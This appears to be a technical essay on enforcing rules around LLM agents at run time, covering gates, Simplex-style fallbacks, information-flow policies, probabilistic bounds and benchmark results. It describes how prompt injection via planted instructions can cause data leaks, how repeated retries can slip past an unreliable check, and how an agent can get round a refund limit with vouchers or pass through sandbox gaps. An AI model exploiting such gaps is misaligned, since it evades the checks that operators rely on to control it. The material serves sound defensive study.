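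In simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, a robot without AgentSpec carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With AgentSpec's rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving system given rules obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it. Checking the rules took milliseconds, while an average run took 25.4 seconds for the coding agent and 9.8 seconds for the robot, not counting any time spent waiting for a person.

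The rules came from detailed descriptions of the same risks that the benchmarks test, so the results show that AgentSpec can express these limits, but not how well its users would anticipate risks nobody had described to them.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks rules about the sequence of tool calls while the model generates its output. In its retail example, the agent may look up an order only after a function has found a customer by email, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C gets the owner from the shop's records through functions that the tools' developers supply. Such a function could also return the total already refunded on an order, which would solve the problem of new sessions.

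Agent-C translates the rules $\Psi$, the history $\tau$ and the proposed call $a$ into logical formulas. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can all be true together, then looks for a finite continuation $\rho$ that would satisfy every rule:

$$a \text{ may run} \iff \exists \rho:\ \tau\, a\, \rho \models \Psi.$$

Checking the rules together can reveal conflicts that separate checks would miss. Suppose one rule requires a confirmation email after every refund, and another forbids all email. Separate checks would let the refund run and then refuse the email. Agent-C refuses the refund because its solver finds no way to continue after it that satisfies both rules.

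When the solver doesn't confirm a call, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With open models, Agent-C can discard just part of the text and resume from there. Companies that host closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again for a complete call. If a model uses up its attempts, it receives an error message.

A rule such as "after opening a file, close it" is harder to enforce. The solver allows any call that leaves the agent able to close the file later. If the agent tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, which its guarantee for completed runs doesn't cover. An edit automaton could instead close the file itself.

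The evaluation used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. A run succeeded only if it completed the task and obeyed the policy.

| Domain and model | Obeyed the policy, without Agent-C | Successful, without Agent-C | Successful, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
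| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

With Agent-C, every run obeyed the policy. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks per domain in which the user pursues a forbidden goal. In the retail runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it.

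Success rates rise partly because of how success is defined. An unguarded run that finishes the task but breaks a rule counts as a failure, so preventing violations can raise the score even if the agent gets no better at the task. Still, the table shows that strict rules needn't reduce the number of tasks an agent completes properly.

The weaker model, Qwen3-32B, gained the most, but its tasks took 44% longer, averaging 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without. The finer control over open models is worth having, because the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded on 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C could discard part of a call and 36.5% when Agent-C had to ask for a new one.

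Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on the same tasks, after writing the airline's and the retailer's policies in its language themselves. Between 65% and 86% of the ordinary runs obeyed the policy, depending on the model and domain. Kamath and colleagues developed a competing system, so they may not have got the best out of AgentSpec. But AgentSpec had perfect results for robots and cars, and the contrast shows how much such scores depend on which rules somebody has written and which limits the language can express.

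### Rules about what influenced a call

Some limits depend on where the content of a call came from. Suppose a customer attaches a letter with a hidden instruction, and the agent then opens another customer's file. An email it sends afterwards may contain the second customer's address, and rule 3 would still allow the call because the recipient is on the order.

No monitor can exactly enforce a ban on such leaks. Whether the email reveals the address depends on whether its text would have been different with a different address, but a monitor observes only the run that happened. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs.

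Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system for such stricter rules. They call it FORGE, and an earlier version had the name PCAS. It records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a graph, with an arrow from each node to later ones that may depend on it. The rules are in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from a database of facts. The central rule of one policy is

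```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE blocks action `a` if `a` sends something outside and both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it. Other rules pass the labels `Tainted` (for untrusted text) and `HasSecret` (for sensitive data) along the arrows. In the shop, the email gets `Tainted` from the letter and `HasSecret` from the other customer's file, so FORGE would block it. An email that depends on only one of the two could be sent.

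The graph treats each message from the model as dependent on everything the model had received in the conversation. It therefore contains many arrows for influences that never occurred, and these cause unnecessary refusals. A missing arrow would be worse, because no rule can cover an influence that the graph omits.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules using a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain planted instructions. In all four setups below, the scaffold also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

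| Setup | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model selects the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, rules on the source of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The strict rules forbid any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text, which prevents much ordinary work. The second set checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target comes from a permitted source. It blocks nearly as many attacks, and the agent completes almost twice as many tasks. Both sets ran on the same enforcement system, so the difference comes from the rules. But even the second set lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points, a large loss for a business that rarely faces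 attacks.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful calls. Excluding those attacks, the rates fall to 0.3% for the strict rules and 0.2% for the others. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

On τ²-bench, where the limits are ordinary business rules, the drawbacks were much smaller. Average success across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini's success on airline tasks fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. The median decision took less than a millisecond, and runtime rose by less than 7%.

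The delay grows when FORGE refuses many calls, because the model has to try again. In a system that searches drug labels for side effects, agents were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before they used the database. Without FORGE, they made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With it they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct, but the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59.

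### Fixing the program before reading the data

CaMeL (2025) limits untrusted text by planning first and executing afterwards, a design that Palumbo and colleagues describe as separating control flow from data flow. A model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. If the request is to summarise a letter and email the summary to a colleague, the program contains only those steps. An instruction hidden in the letter can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the summary to somebody else.

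The text can still affect the arguments of the steps. If the program takes the recipient's address from the letter, whoever wrote the letter chooses the recipient, so the design also needs rules about where arguments may come from. The design is harder to use when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. It also assumes the user's request can be trusted, but the shop's agent takes requests from customers who may want money they aren't owed, so the shop would need its refund limit even if it fixed every program in advance.

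### Where the rules come from

Most companies have a policy document that could supply rules, but its authors usually assume that a human employee will apply it. An employee would notice that a third refund on one order is odd, so nobody thought to write a rule about it.

Hazard analysis starts from possible harm instead. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, begins with a list of losses, such as money paid in error or the disclosure of a customer's address. For each action that a controller can take, the analyst asks how it could lead to a loss if the controller

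- fails to take it,
- takes it when it shouldn't,
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

For refunds, the question about order suggests a rule that the returned goods must arrive before the agent pays. The question about continuing too long leads to the running total. Failing to pay a refund is also a hazard, but a gate can't correct that by refusing calls, so the shop needs a deadline and a member of staff. The rules depend on how well the analyst knows the business, because a loss left off the list produces no rule.

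Somebody then has to turn the requirements into code. Models can help, as AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes for Dogwood. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the retail tasks from the policy text. The rules contained some unnecessary checks, but agents running under them obeyed the policy and completed tasks exactly as often as with the hand-written rules.

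Wang and colleagues had less success when OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote the rules. Those rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped, but it also reports a recall of 70.96%, so it is unclear how many risky cases they missed.

When given examples of important system files, o1 wrote a rule that protected only those files. When told not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, it banned all pouring, including watering a plant. It also wrote a speed limit for fog and rain that applied only in the fast lane. All three rules would run reliably as code, but each would enforce something other than what its author wanted.

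### Finding errors in the rules

To validate translated policies, Palumbo and colleagues check whether every requirement in the document has at least one rule (coverage) and whether the document justifies every rule (faithfulness). Other methods test what the rules do or compare them with one another.

| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A harm that the policy document ignores | Mistakes in the code |
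| Coverage check | A requirement without a rule | A rule that is present but wrong |
| Faithfulness check | A rule that the document doesn't support | A requirement missing from the document |
| Example calls | A wrong decision on a known case | Cases that nobody wrote down |
| Automated analysis | Contradictions, redundant rules, changes that widen a permission | A consistent set of rules with the wrong limit |
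| Trial without enforcement | Refusals of ordinary work | Rare attacks |

Examples should include calls that must pass as well as calls that must fail. A test in which the robot waters a plant would have shown that the ban on pouring was too broad. For rules that depend on earlier calls, each example has to be a sequence of calls, such as two refunds of 400 on one order. Developers can generate many sequences automatically, but somebody still has to decide whether each one should pass.

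Automated analysis can cover far more cases than examples can, because it can compare an old and a new set of rules for every possible request, as the Cedar analysis in AgentCore does. Palumbo and colleagues, who use recursive rules to trace influence through the graph, caution that such analyses aren't always complete for rules of that kind.

AWS offers a log-only mode, in which AgentCore records what a Dogwood policy would have decided but doesn't enforce it. A trial in this mode would quickly reveal a check that mostly rejects legitimate calls, as one of the airline agent's checks does. During the trial, the new rule doesn't block harmful calls.

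Two example rules from Kamath and colleagues show why a company needs more than one of these methods. One is for a retailer whose policy lets customers prove their identity by email or by name and postcode. The rule accepts only the email function, so it would refuse a customer who had given a name and postcode. Either an example call that should pass or a trial would reveal this error.

The other policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The printed rule accepts the original method or any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, the rule allows a refund to someone else's gift card. A simple coverage check passes because the requirement has a rule, and automated analysis finds no contradiction. A careful faithfulness check could reveal the missing condition,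 and a test with someone else's gift card certainly would, if the tester thought to include one.

The printed rules may be simplified for the paper. But if an evaluation used the printed gift-card rule to measure obedience, an agent that paid every refund to a stranger's card would score 100%. Palumbo and colleagues therefore guarantee only compliance with the policy, and assume that the policy represents what the user intends.

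## When does a guarantee hold whatever the model proposes?

Even if the shop's rules are exactly what it wants, the gate can let a bad call through when it relies on a wrong record, or when the model gets enough tries at an unreliable check. A refusal can also come too late, after the model has left a job half done. Control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, with complex control software in place of the language model.

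### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed an improved production process, partly because the last change to its control code had halted the plant. Engineers usually protected such systems by running copies of a program on several computers and following the majority. But an upgrade then has no effect until most of the copies run it, at which point a bug in the new version brings the system down.

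The Simplex architecture instead pairs the new controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified. The new controller can be one that nobody knows how to verify, such as a neural network. It normally runs the system, but a switch gives control to the simpler one before the system reaches a state that the simpler one couldn't handle. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process so that engineers could upgrade the software while the equipment ran.

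Sha explains the idea with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a faster one. Fixed code lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not change, add or delete any, and then checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items. The output is always correct, even if a person sorts by hand in place of the fast program.

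This works because it is easy to check that a list is in order. It may be impossible to check that a control command is the right one, so the switch applies a weaker test. It rejects any command that might take the system out of the range in which the simple controller can stabilise it, and lets the others run. Similarly, the shop's gate can't check whether a refund of 120 is the best answer to a complaint about a kettle, but it can check that the shop could absorb a mistake of that size.

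The Boeing 777 has a similar design. Sophisticated new software normally controls the aircraft, while a second controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747. The aircraft should always stay within the range that the older laws can handle.

Sha requires that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs in time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, met the first condition by running a neural controller in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback controller in another, so that an attack on the neural controller's machine couldn't spread to the other. The shop should likewise keep its gate and its refund records where the agent's scripts can't modify them.

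### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A switch that waits until the system reaches a limit acts too late. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on an earlier paper by Sha, compares this to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. The switch has to act while the system is still in a smaller region, from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits and bring it back to normal. Sprague and Ögren's cart, for example, has to start braking halfway to the end of its track.

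Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, wrote the switch as a formula for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path on a pavement two metres wide. With $C_p$ as the learned controller and $C_a$ as the fallback, the switch chooses

$$D(x) = \begin{cases} C_p(x) & \text{if } x' \in X_S \text{ and } t \ge t_{HA} + T_d, \\ C_a(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

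Here $x'$ is the predicted state after one more control period under the learned controller, and $X_S$ is the region from which the fallback can recover without breaking a safety rule. One step of prediction is enough because the switch runs again at the next step. The second condition keeps the fallback in control for at least $T_d$ after it takes over at $t_{HA}$. Without it, the two controllers might alternate so quickly that the robot becomes unstable, even if each is stable alone.

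A fallback can be very simple. Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, falls back on a predefined roll and pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Another design keeps the last safe trajectory it has computed and can return to it at any time. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the fallback, so the fallback can be a neural network too (*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, 2021).

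### Recovery when the action is an email or a payment

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the layer that monitors vehicles and robots that use language models. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting it to agents that act through software as an open problem, because their failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. But the switch can reject a bad command without knowing what caused it. It is harder to decide which states are recoverable and what the fallback should do. Stopping an agent doesn't undo an email it has just sent, whereas an aircraft that has pulled up is out of danger for the moment.

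Sha and colleagues defined a safety margin that suits actions of this kind. They divide a system's states into operational states, mishap states (in which damage occurs) and hazardous states (which are neither). In a system that moves in discrete steps, the margin is the smallest number of hazardous states between normal operation and a mishap. Pressing down the cap of a child-proof medicine bottle, for example, puts the bottle in a hazardous state. A refund that takes effect in a single call has a margin of zero. The one-hour hold at the payment provider adds one hazardous state and a queue for staff approval adds another, but these help only if somebody looks for wrong refunds in the meantime.

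Stopping can also cause harm. Suppose a customer wants a larger kettle, and the agent cancels the old order before placing the new one. If the stop flag is set between the two calls, the customer gets neither kettle. The state is recoverable only if fixed code can complete or reverse the exchange without the model. The gate should therefore refuse the cancellation until the shop has reserved the larger kettle, so that fixed code can complete the exchange from the records.

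Databases reverse half-finished jobs with sagas, which pair each step with a compensating action that offsets it. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares these actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. A language model generates the recovery logic, so this fallback lacks the independence that Simplex requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compensation can also fail. A retry is safe only if the first attempt is known not to have run, a repeat has no further effect, or the system removes duplicates. If the connection to the payment provider breaks during a refund, simply retrying may pay the customer twice.

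According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), the scaffold can always roll back an agent's context by cutting off the latest part, but it can reverse changes outside the context only if a compensating action exists. If the shop rolls back the conversation but not the refund, the customer still has the money and the model's context has no record of the refund.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have recorded that state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back without anyone's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The paper sorts actions into five classes, and the last column of the table adds examples from the shop.

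| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Look up an order |
| Restorable | Write back the saved state | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note, with a copy saved |
| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Book a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Pay a refund to a customer's bank account |
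| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | Email a customer's address to a stranger |

A draft register of 536 tools puts 115 in the irreversible class. That number is uncertain because the register was drafted with AI assistance. Sufi, also using AI suggestions, reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings, of which 67 were in a higher class than the register's and six were in a lower one.

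The class can also depend on earlier calls. Fetching a web page looks harmless, but after an agent has read private data, the request can carry some of it to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that treats such requests as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs that contained attacks, 29 of which they could trace to a specific action. This gate would have asked for approval of the action in all 29, compared with 18 for a gate that asks before every write. On 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked only nine more times than the other gate. No model reacted to the refusals in this replay, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the gate would prevent in use.

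Restoring an exact copy of the old state can erase other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring the whole file after an agent's edit always erased what somebody else had written since. A merge preserved the later work when it was in a separate paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the original state exactly, but erased a row that another person had added to the table. A state should therefore count as recoverable only if code can remove the agent's mistake and keep everybody else's work.

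For emails and most payments, the only dependable time to intervene is before the call. *Parallax* (2026) saves a snapshot before each destructive local action, but asks for human approval of outside actions that it can't reverse. The safe fallback before such a call is to hold it, gather more evidence or ask a person. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging language models' advice in industrial plants, accepts all three as valid when the evidence is poor, even if the model has misdiagnosed the fault. Holding is safe only while waiting does no harm, so a message about a kettle that has caught fire needs a different fallback from a complaint about a scratch.

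### A bound that leaves the model out

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out when a gate's guarantee does not depend on the component that proposes actions. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, marked draft version 0.5, but the main proof is short enough to follow.

Let $x_t$ be the true state of the world at step $t$. A contract specifies which states count as violations, such as one in which the shop has paid more than 500 on an order without approval. An action is viable in state $x$ if it preserves the contract and leaves the fallback able to work. Deleting the staff's approval queue moves no money, but it isn't viable because the shop's fallback needs the queue. Let $A_{\text{viable}}(x)$ be the set of actions viable in $x$.

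The gate doesn't know $x_t$ exactly. From what it can observe, it computes a certified set $\hat A_t$ of actions that it is willing to admit. If the model proposes $g_t$, the system carries out

$$a_t = \begin{cases} g_t & \text{if } g_t \in \hat A_t, \\ \text{the fallback} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This formula is part of the no-bypass assumption, which also requires that the model has no other way to act. For example, a script that can reach a mail server violates this assumption. Wan and colleagues point out that if the model can act directly with probability $p$, the chance of a violation is at least $p$ times the rate at which the model makes bad choices, and nothing limits that rate.

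The certified set also must not depend on new text from the model. The gate reads every call, but only to test whether it belongs to a set that the records have already determined. If the shop has refunded 400 on an order, the set contains further refunds of up to 100, whatever amount the model proposes and however it justifies that amount. Letting the model's suggestions shrink the set would be harmless, but a rule that skips the check when the model reports high confidence would let the model bypass the gate.

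A set fails if it contains even one action that isn't viable. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be an upper limit on the probability that the set fails at step $t$, given everything the gate could observe beforehand and whichever model is in use. Let $\eta$ be the risk left over from the design, such as the chance that the fallback doesn't work as its engineers proved. Then, for a run of $T$ steps,

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta.$$

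The proof starts from the fact that the system only carries out proposals in the set. If it carries out a bad one, the set must have contained a bad action. Conversely, if the set contains a bad action, some model could propose it, since Wan and colleagues allow for a model that knows the true state and the whole set. The worst-case probability that a bad proposal takes effect therefore equals the probability that the set contains a bad action.

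If no set fails during a run, the system either carries out a viable proposal or uses the fallback at each step. The design-time proof covers exactly these runs, so a violation requires either a failed set at some step or a failure of the design. The probability that at least one of these events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives the bound.

The model doesn't appear in the formula, so the shop can replace it, even mid-run, without repeating the safety argument, as long as the gate, its view of the state and the fallback stay the same. A worse model leads to more refusals and fewer solved complaints but doesn't change the bound.

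However, the bound can be too loose to be useful. If each set has a 0.05% chance of failing and $\eta$ is 1%, the bound is 11% for a run of 200 steps, but exceeds 100% for a run of 2,000 steps, which makes it meaningless. The actual chance of harm may also be lower than the bound, because an action outside the viable set lacks a proof of safety but may still be harmless.

The theorem assumes a single gate. Wan and colleagues caution that the accounting must be redone if several gates guard different channels. This matters for agents that use a gateway for remote tools and a sandbox for local commands, because each may have no record of what the other has admitted.

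*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) claims that no single layer of enforcement can make a language model agent safe, because nobody can list all the ways the agent may fail. The theorem partly answers this argument, since a gate needs a way to identify viable actions, not an account of how a model might come to propose a bad one. But the guarantee covers only what is in the contract, so a contract about refunds does not protect against a misleading reply.

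### Repeated tries against an unreliable check

Many gates use a different method. They examine each proposal separately with a test that has a known error rate. Suppose a learned gate reads the reason given for each refund and wrongly admits 5% of bad ones. If the model proposes a bad refund, receives a refusal and tries again with another reason, it gets a new chance each time. With independent errors, the probability that the gate admits at least one of $k$ bad proposals is

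$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k.$$

The chance that at least one harmful proposal passes the test is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The test's error rate is still what its developers measured, but they measured the risk of a single proposal, and the shop loses money if any harmful proposal passes.

The errors need not be independent. A test might make the same mistake on every version of a request, or each version might fail in different circumstances. Wan and colleagues give the limits for both cases.

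| Bad proposals | Same verdict every time | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

A learned gate that reads 50 versions of one excuse probably falls somewhere between the first two columns. But if the gate explains each refusal, the model can use the explanation to improve its next attempt, which none of the columns accounts for. This can happen without malice, because agents routinely retry after an error, and several of the gates in earlier sections return a reason so that the agent will try again.

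If errors are independent, having a person take over after three refusals keeps the risk at 14%, provided that the refusal count, like the refund total, carries over between conversations. Alternatively, the shop could require a lower error rate for each test. For 10 proposals fixed in advance, a rate of 0.5% each keeps the total risk at or below 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

Wan and colleagues instead require the gate to limit the probability that the certified set contains any bad action. Letting the model try again then adds no risk at that step, because the limit already covers the case where the model finds the worst action in the set.

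### A fixed rule still needs the true state

A rule such as "at most 500 in total per order" has no error rate of this kind, so repeating a refused call never gets it through. Apart from a design mistake, the rule can fail only if it is applied to wrong information about the world.

Wan and colleagues separate these risks. The gate keeps a set $C_t$ of states that it can't rule out, and should admit only actions that are viable in all of them. For example, if the payment provider hasn't confirmed a refund of 400, the true total is either 0 or 400. Further refunds of up to 100 are acceptable in both cases, so those are the ones to admit. Let $\Gamma$ be the probability that the true state is ever outside $C_t$ during the run, and $\varepsilon_t$ the probability that the gate's computation at step $t$ admits something it shouldn't, given $C_t$. The bound becomes

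$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

If fixed code guarantees that the gate admits only actions viable in every state in $C_t$, each $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. The limit is then $\Gamma + \eta$, because the gate's decisions no longer add to it at each step. Classic Simplex is the special case in which the gate also has the exact state, so only $\eta$ remains. Shielding, a related method from reinforcement learning, fits the same scheme.

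The sampling error $\varepsilon_t$ is zero only if the code admits nothing outside the correct set. Running without random sampling doesn't guarantee this. Li and colleagues' classifier runs that way, but a model that rewrites its request 50 times submits 50 different texts, and the classifier may misjudge any of them.

That leaves $\Gamma$, which is easy to underestimate. Suppose a rule depends on 13 fields in the shop's records, each of which is correct 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 are correct only 51% of the time, so even a flawless rule would use at least one wrong fact in about half of all cases.

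$\Gamma$ also has to hold whichever model is in use. If the shop measures how often its records are wrong while one model is running, the result may not apply to the next model, which might make more calls at once or leave misleading notes in the customer's file. Wan and colleagues make the same point about error rates calibrated on one system's behaviour.

Better records leave fewer possible states for the gate to check, so it can allow more actions. For instance, once the provider reports that the refund of 400 failed, the limit for the next refund rises from 100 to 500. In this design, poor information mostly causes the gate to block useful actions, provided that the gate accounts for how poor the information is.

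### Two requests with identical records

Sometimes careful record-keeping doesn't help, because two cases that call for different decisions have identical records. Suppose two customers each ask for a refund of 120 for a broken kettle, and their orders, messages and histories are the same, but only one kettle is actually broken. The shop wants to pay only the customer whose kettle is broken.

Wan and colleagues prove a limit for such cases. Let $x$ be the honest case and $x'$ the fraudulent one, and suppose that paying is viable in $x$ but not in $x'$. The gate admits the payment in the honest case with probability at least $1 - \beta$, so $\beta$ measures lost usefulness. In the fraudulent case, the certified set contains a bad action with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. Finally, $\delta$ measures how well the gate's information distinguishes the two cases. It is the largest difference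 between the probabilities that the two cases give to any one observation or group of observations, and ranges from 0 for identical records to 1 for records that always differ. Then

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

The gate's decision depends only on its information, so the probability that it admits the payment can differ between the two cases by at most $\delta$. If the gate admits at least $1 - \beta$ of honest requests, it must also admit at least $1 - \beta - \delta$ of fraudulent ones, and each fraudulent payment it admits is a failure of the certified set.

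When the records are identical, $\delta = 0$. A gate that has to be useful 95% of the time has $\beta = 0.05$, so its risk in the fraudulent case is at least 0.95. A better rule, a larger classifier or more analysis of the same records can't lower this bound.

New evidence can help a gate separate fraudulent claims from honest ones. Suppose the shop asks for a photo, and a check flags 70% of the fraudulent photos and 10% of the honest ones. If the result of the check is the only difference between the cases, $\delta = 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$. A gate that pays whenever the check raises no flag pays 90% of honest customers and 30% of fraudulent ones. The share of fraudulent customers paid, the share of honest customers refused and $\delta$ add up to $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1$, the minimum possible, so no gate with the same information could pay 90% of honest customers and less than 30% of fraudulent ones.

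The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every request, but the average loss may still be tolerable. Fraudulent refunds can be rare even when the risk is 0.95. If one request in a hundred is false, a gate that pays 95% of all requests, whether true or false, loses money on slightly less than 1% of them, which a shop might accept. That share would rise with the number of false requests, and customers may make more of them if they discover that the gate pays false requests as often as true ones.

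The limit also depends on the contract. Both customers want a refund of 120, so a rule against unapproved refunds above 500 correctly treats them the same. The gate can enforce that rule perfectly because the records always show whether a refund would break it. It can't enforce "never pay a fraudulent claim", which is closer to what the shop wants, because the records don't always show whether a claim is fraudulent.

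The shop can still operate safely without telling the customers apart. It can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for instance by refunding only at a counter where staff inspect the kettle first. It can also choose an action that is acceptable in both cases, such as sending a prepaid return label, and wait until the warehouse has examined the kettle. If no useful action is acceptable in both, the gate has to use the fallback and pass the request to an employee. An employee who sees only the same records can't tell the customers apart either, so the handover helps only if it provides new information, such as from a phone call or an inspection of the kettle.

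## How can a learned component obey the rules and defeat their purpose?

The shop's gate holds an unapproved refund of 740 however often the model proposes it. Suppose the shop then adds a tool that issues vouchers. After a refusal, the model may offer the customer a voucher for 740 instead. No rule mentions vouchers, so the gate admits the call, and the shop gives away the same amount without approval. This can happen without the model intending any harm, because a voucher is another way to settle the customer's complaint.

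The refund rule worked as written but no longer served its purpose. A learned component can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose in six ways, each with a standard remedy.

| Gap | Standard remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A rule tests the form of an action, but the harm lies in its effect | Limit the effect, for example with a sandbox | Some legitimate tools stop working |
| A permitted tool can carry out a whole plan of its own | Narrower tools, or confinement of whatever the tool runs | Slower work and more rules |
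| Harmless steps add up across time or subagents | Shared totals | Agents use up one another's allowance |
| A condition relies on a model's report or judgement | Records that the model can't write | Many facts are in no record |
| An action changes what later decisions read | Rules and records out of the agent's reach | A person has to make legitimate changes |
| An effect passes through no gate | A boundary around the whole process | More setup and administration |

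### Form and effect

Shell commands show the first gap most clearly, because the same command can be written in many ways. A Claude Code rule for commands compares a pattern with the text the model writes. Anthropic states that such a rule covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It also calls patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments fragile, since a pattern for one website misses requests to the same site that are worded differently. If an allow rule fails to match a command, Claude Code usually prompts the user. If a deny rule fails to match, the command may still run, depending on the other rules and the permission mode.

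Claude Code reduces the problem by making allow rules harder to match than deny rules when a file path is a link to another file. An allow rule applies only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either does. An ambiguous path therefore leads to a refusal or a prompt more often than to an unwanted permission. Other gates could copy this, but no list of equivalent forms is complete.

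Anthropic advises adding a sandbox when limits on file and network access must hold. According to its *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox enforces these limits "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Anthropic explains that the sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network because an agent without network limits could send out secret keys, and one without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

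The sandbox also has limitations. In June 2026, its default settings let commands read almost the entire computer, including files that hold login credentials, so administrators had to block those files themselves. Some tools don't work inside the sandbox. A company can exclude them, but they then run outside it, and Anthropic noted that developers could always add further exclusions. If the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless an administrator had configured it to fail instead.

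A sandbox can't identify a voucher, so to limit the effect the shop has to keep one total per order of what it has lost through refunds, vouchers and free replacements. Somebody must then decide how much a replacement kettle adds to that total, and check every new tool for ways to give away value. The shop can at least block new tools until somebody has checked them.

### The confused deputy

Two calls can also look the same but differ in whose authority they use. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, let users name a file to receive debugging output. The operating system also let the compiler write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics there. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. One user named the billing file for the debugging output,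 and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

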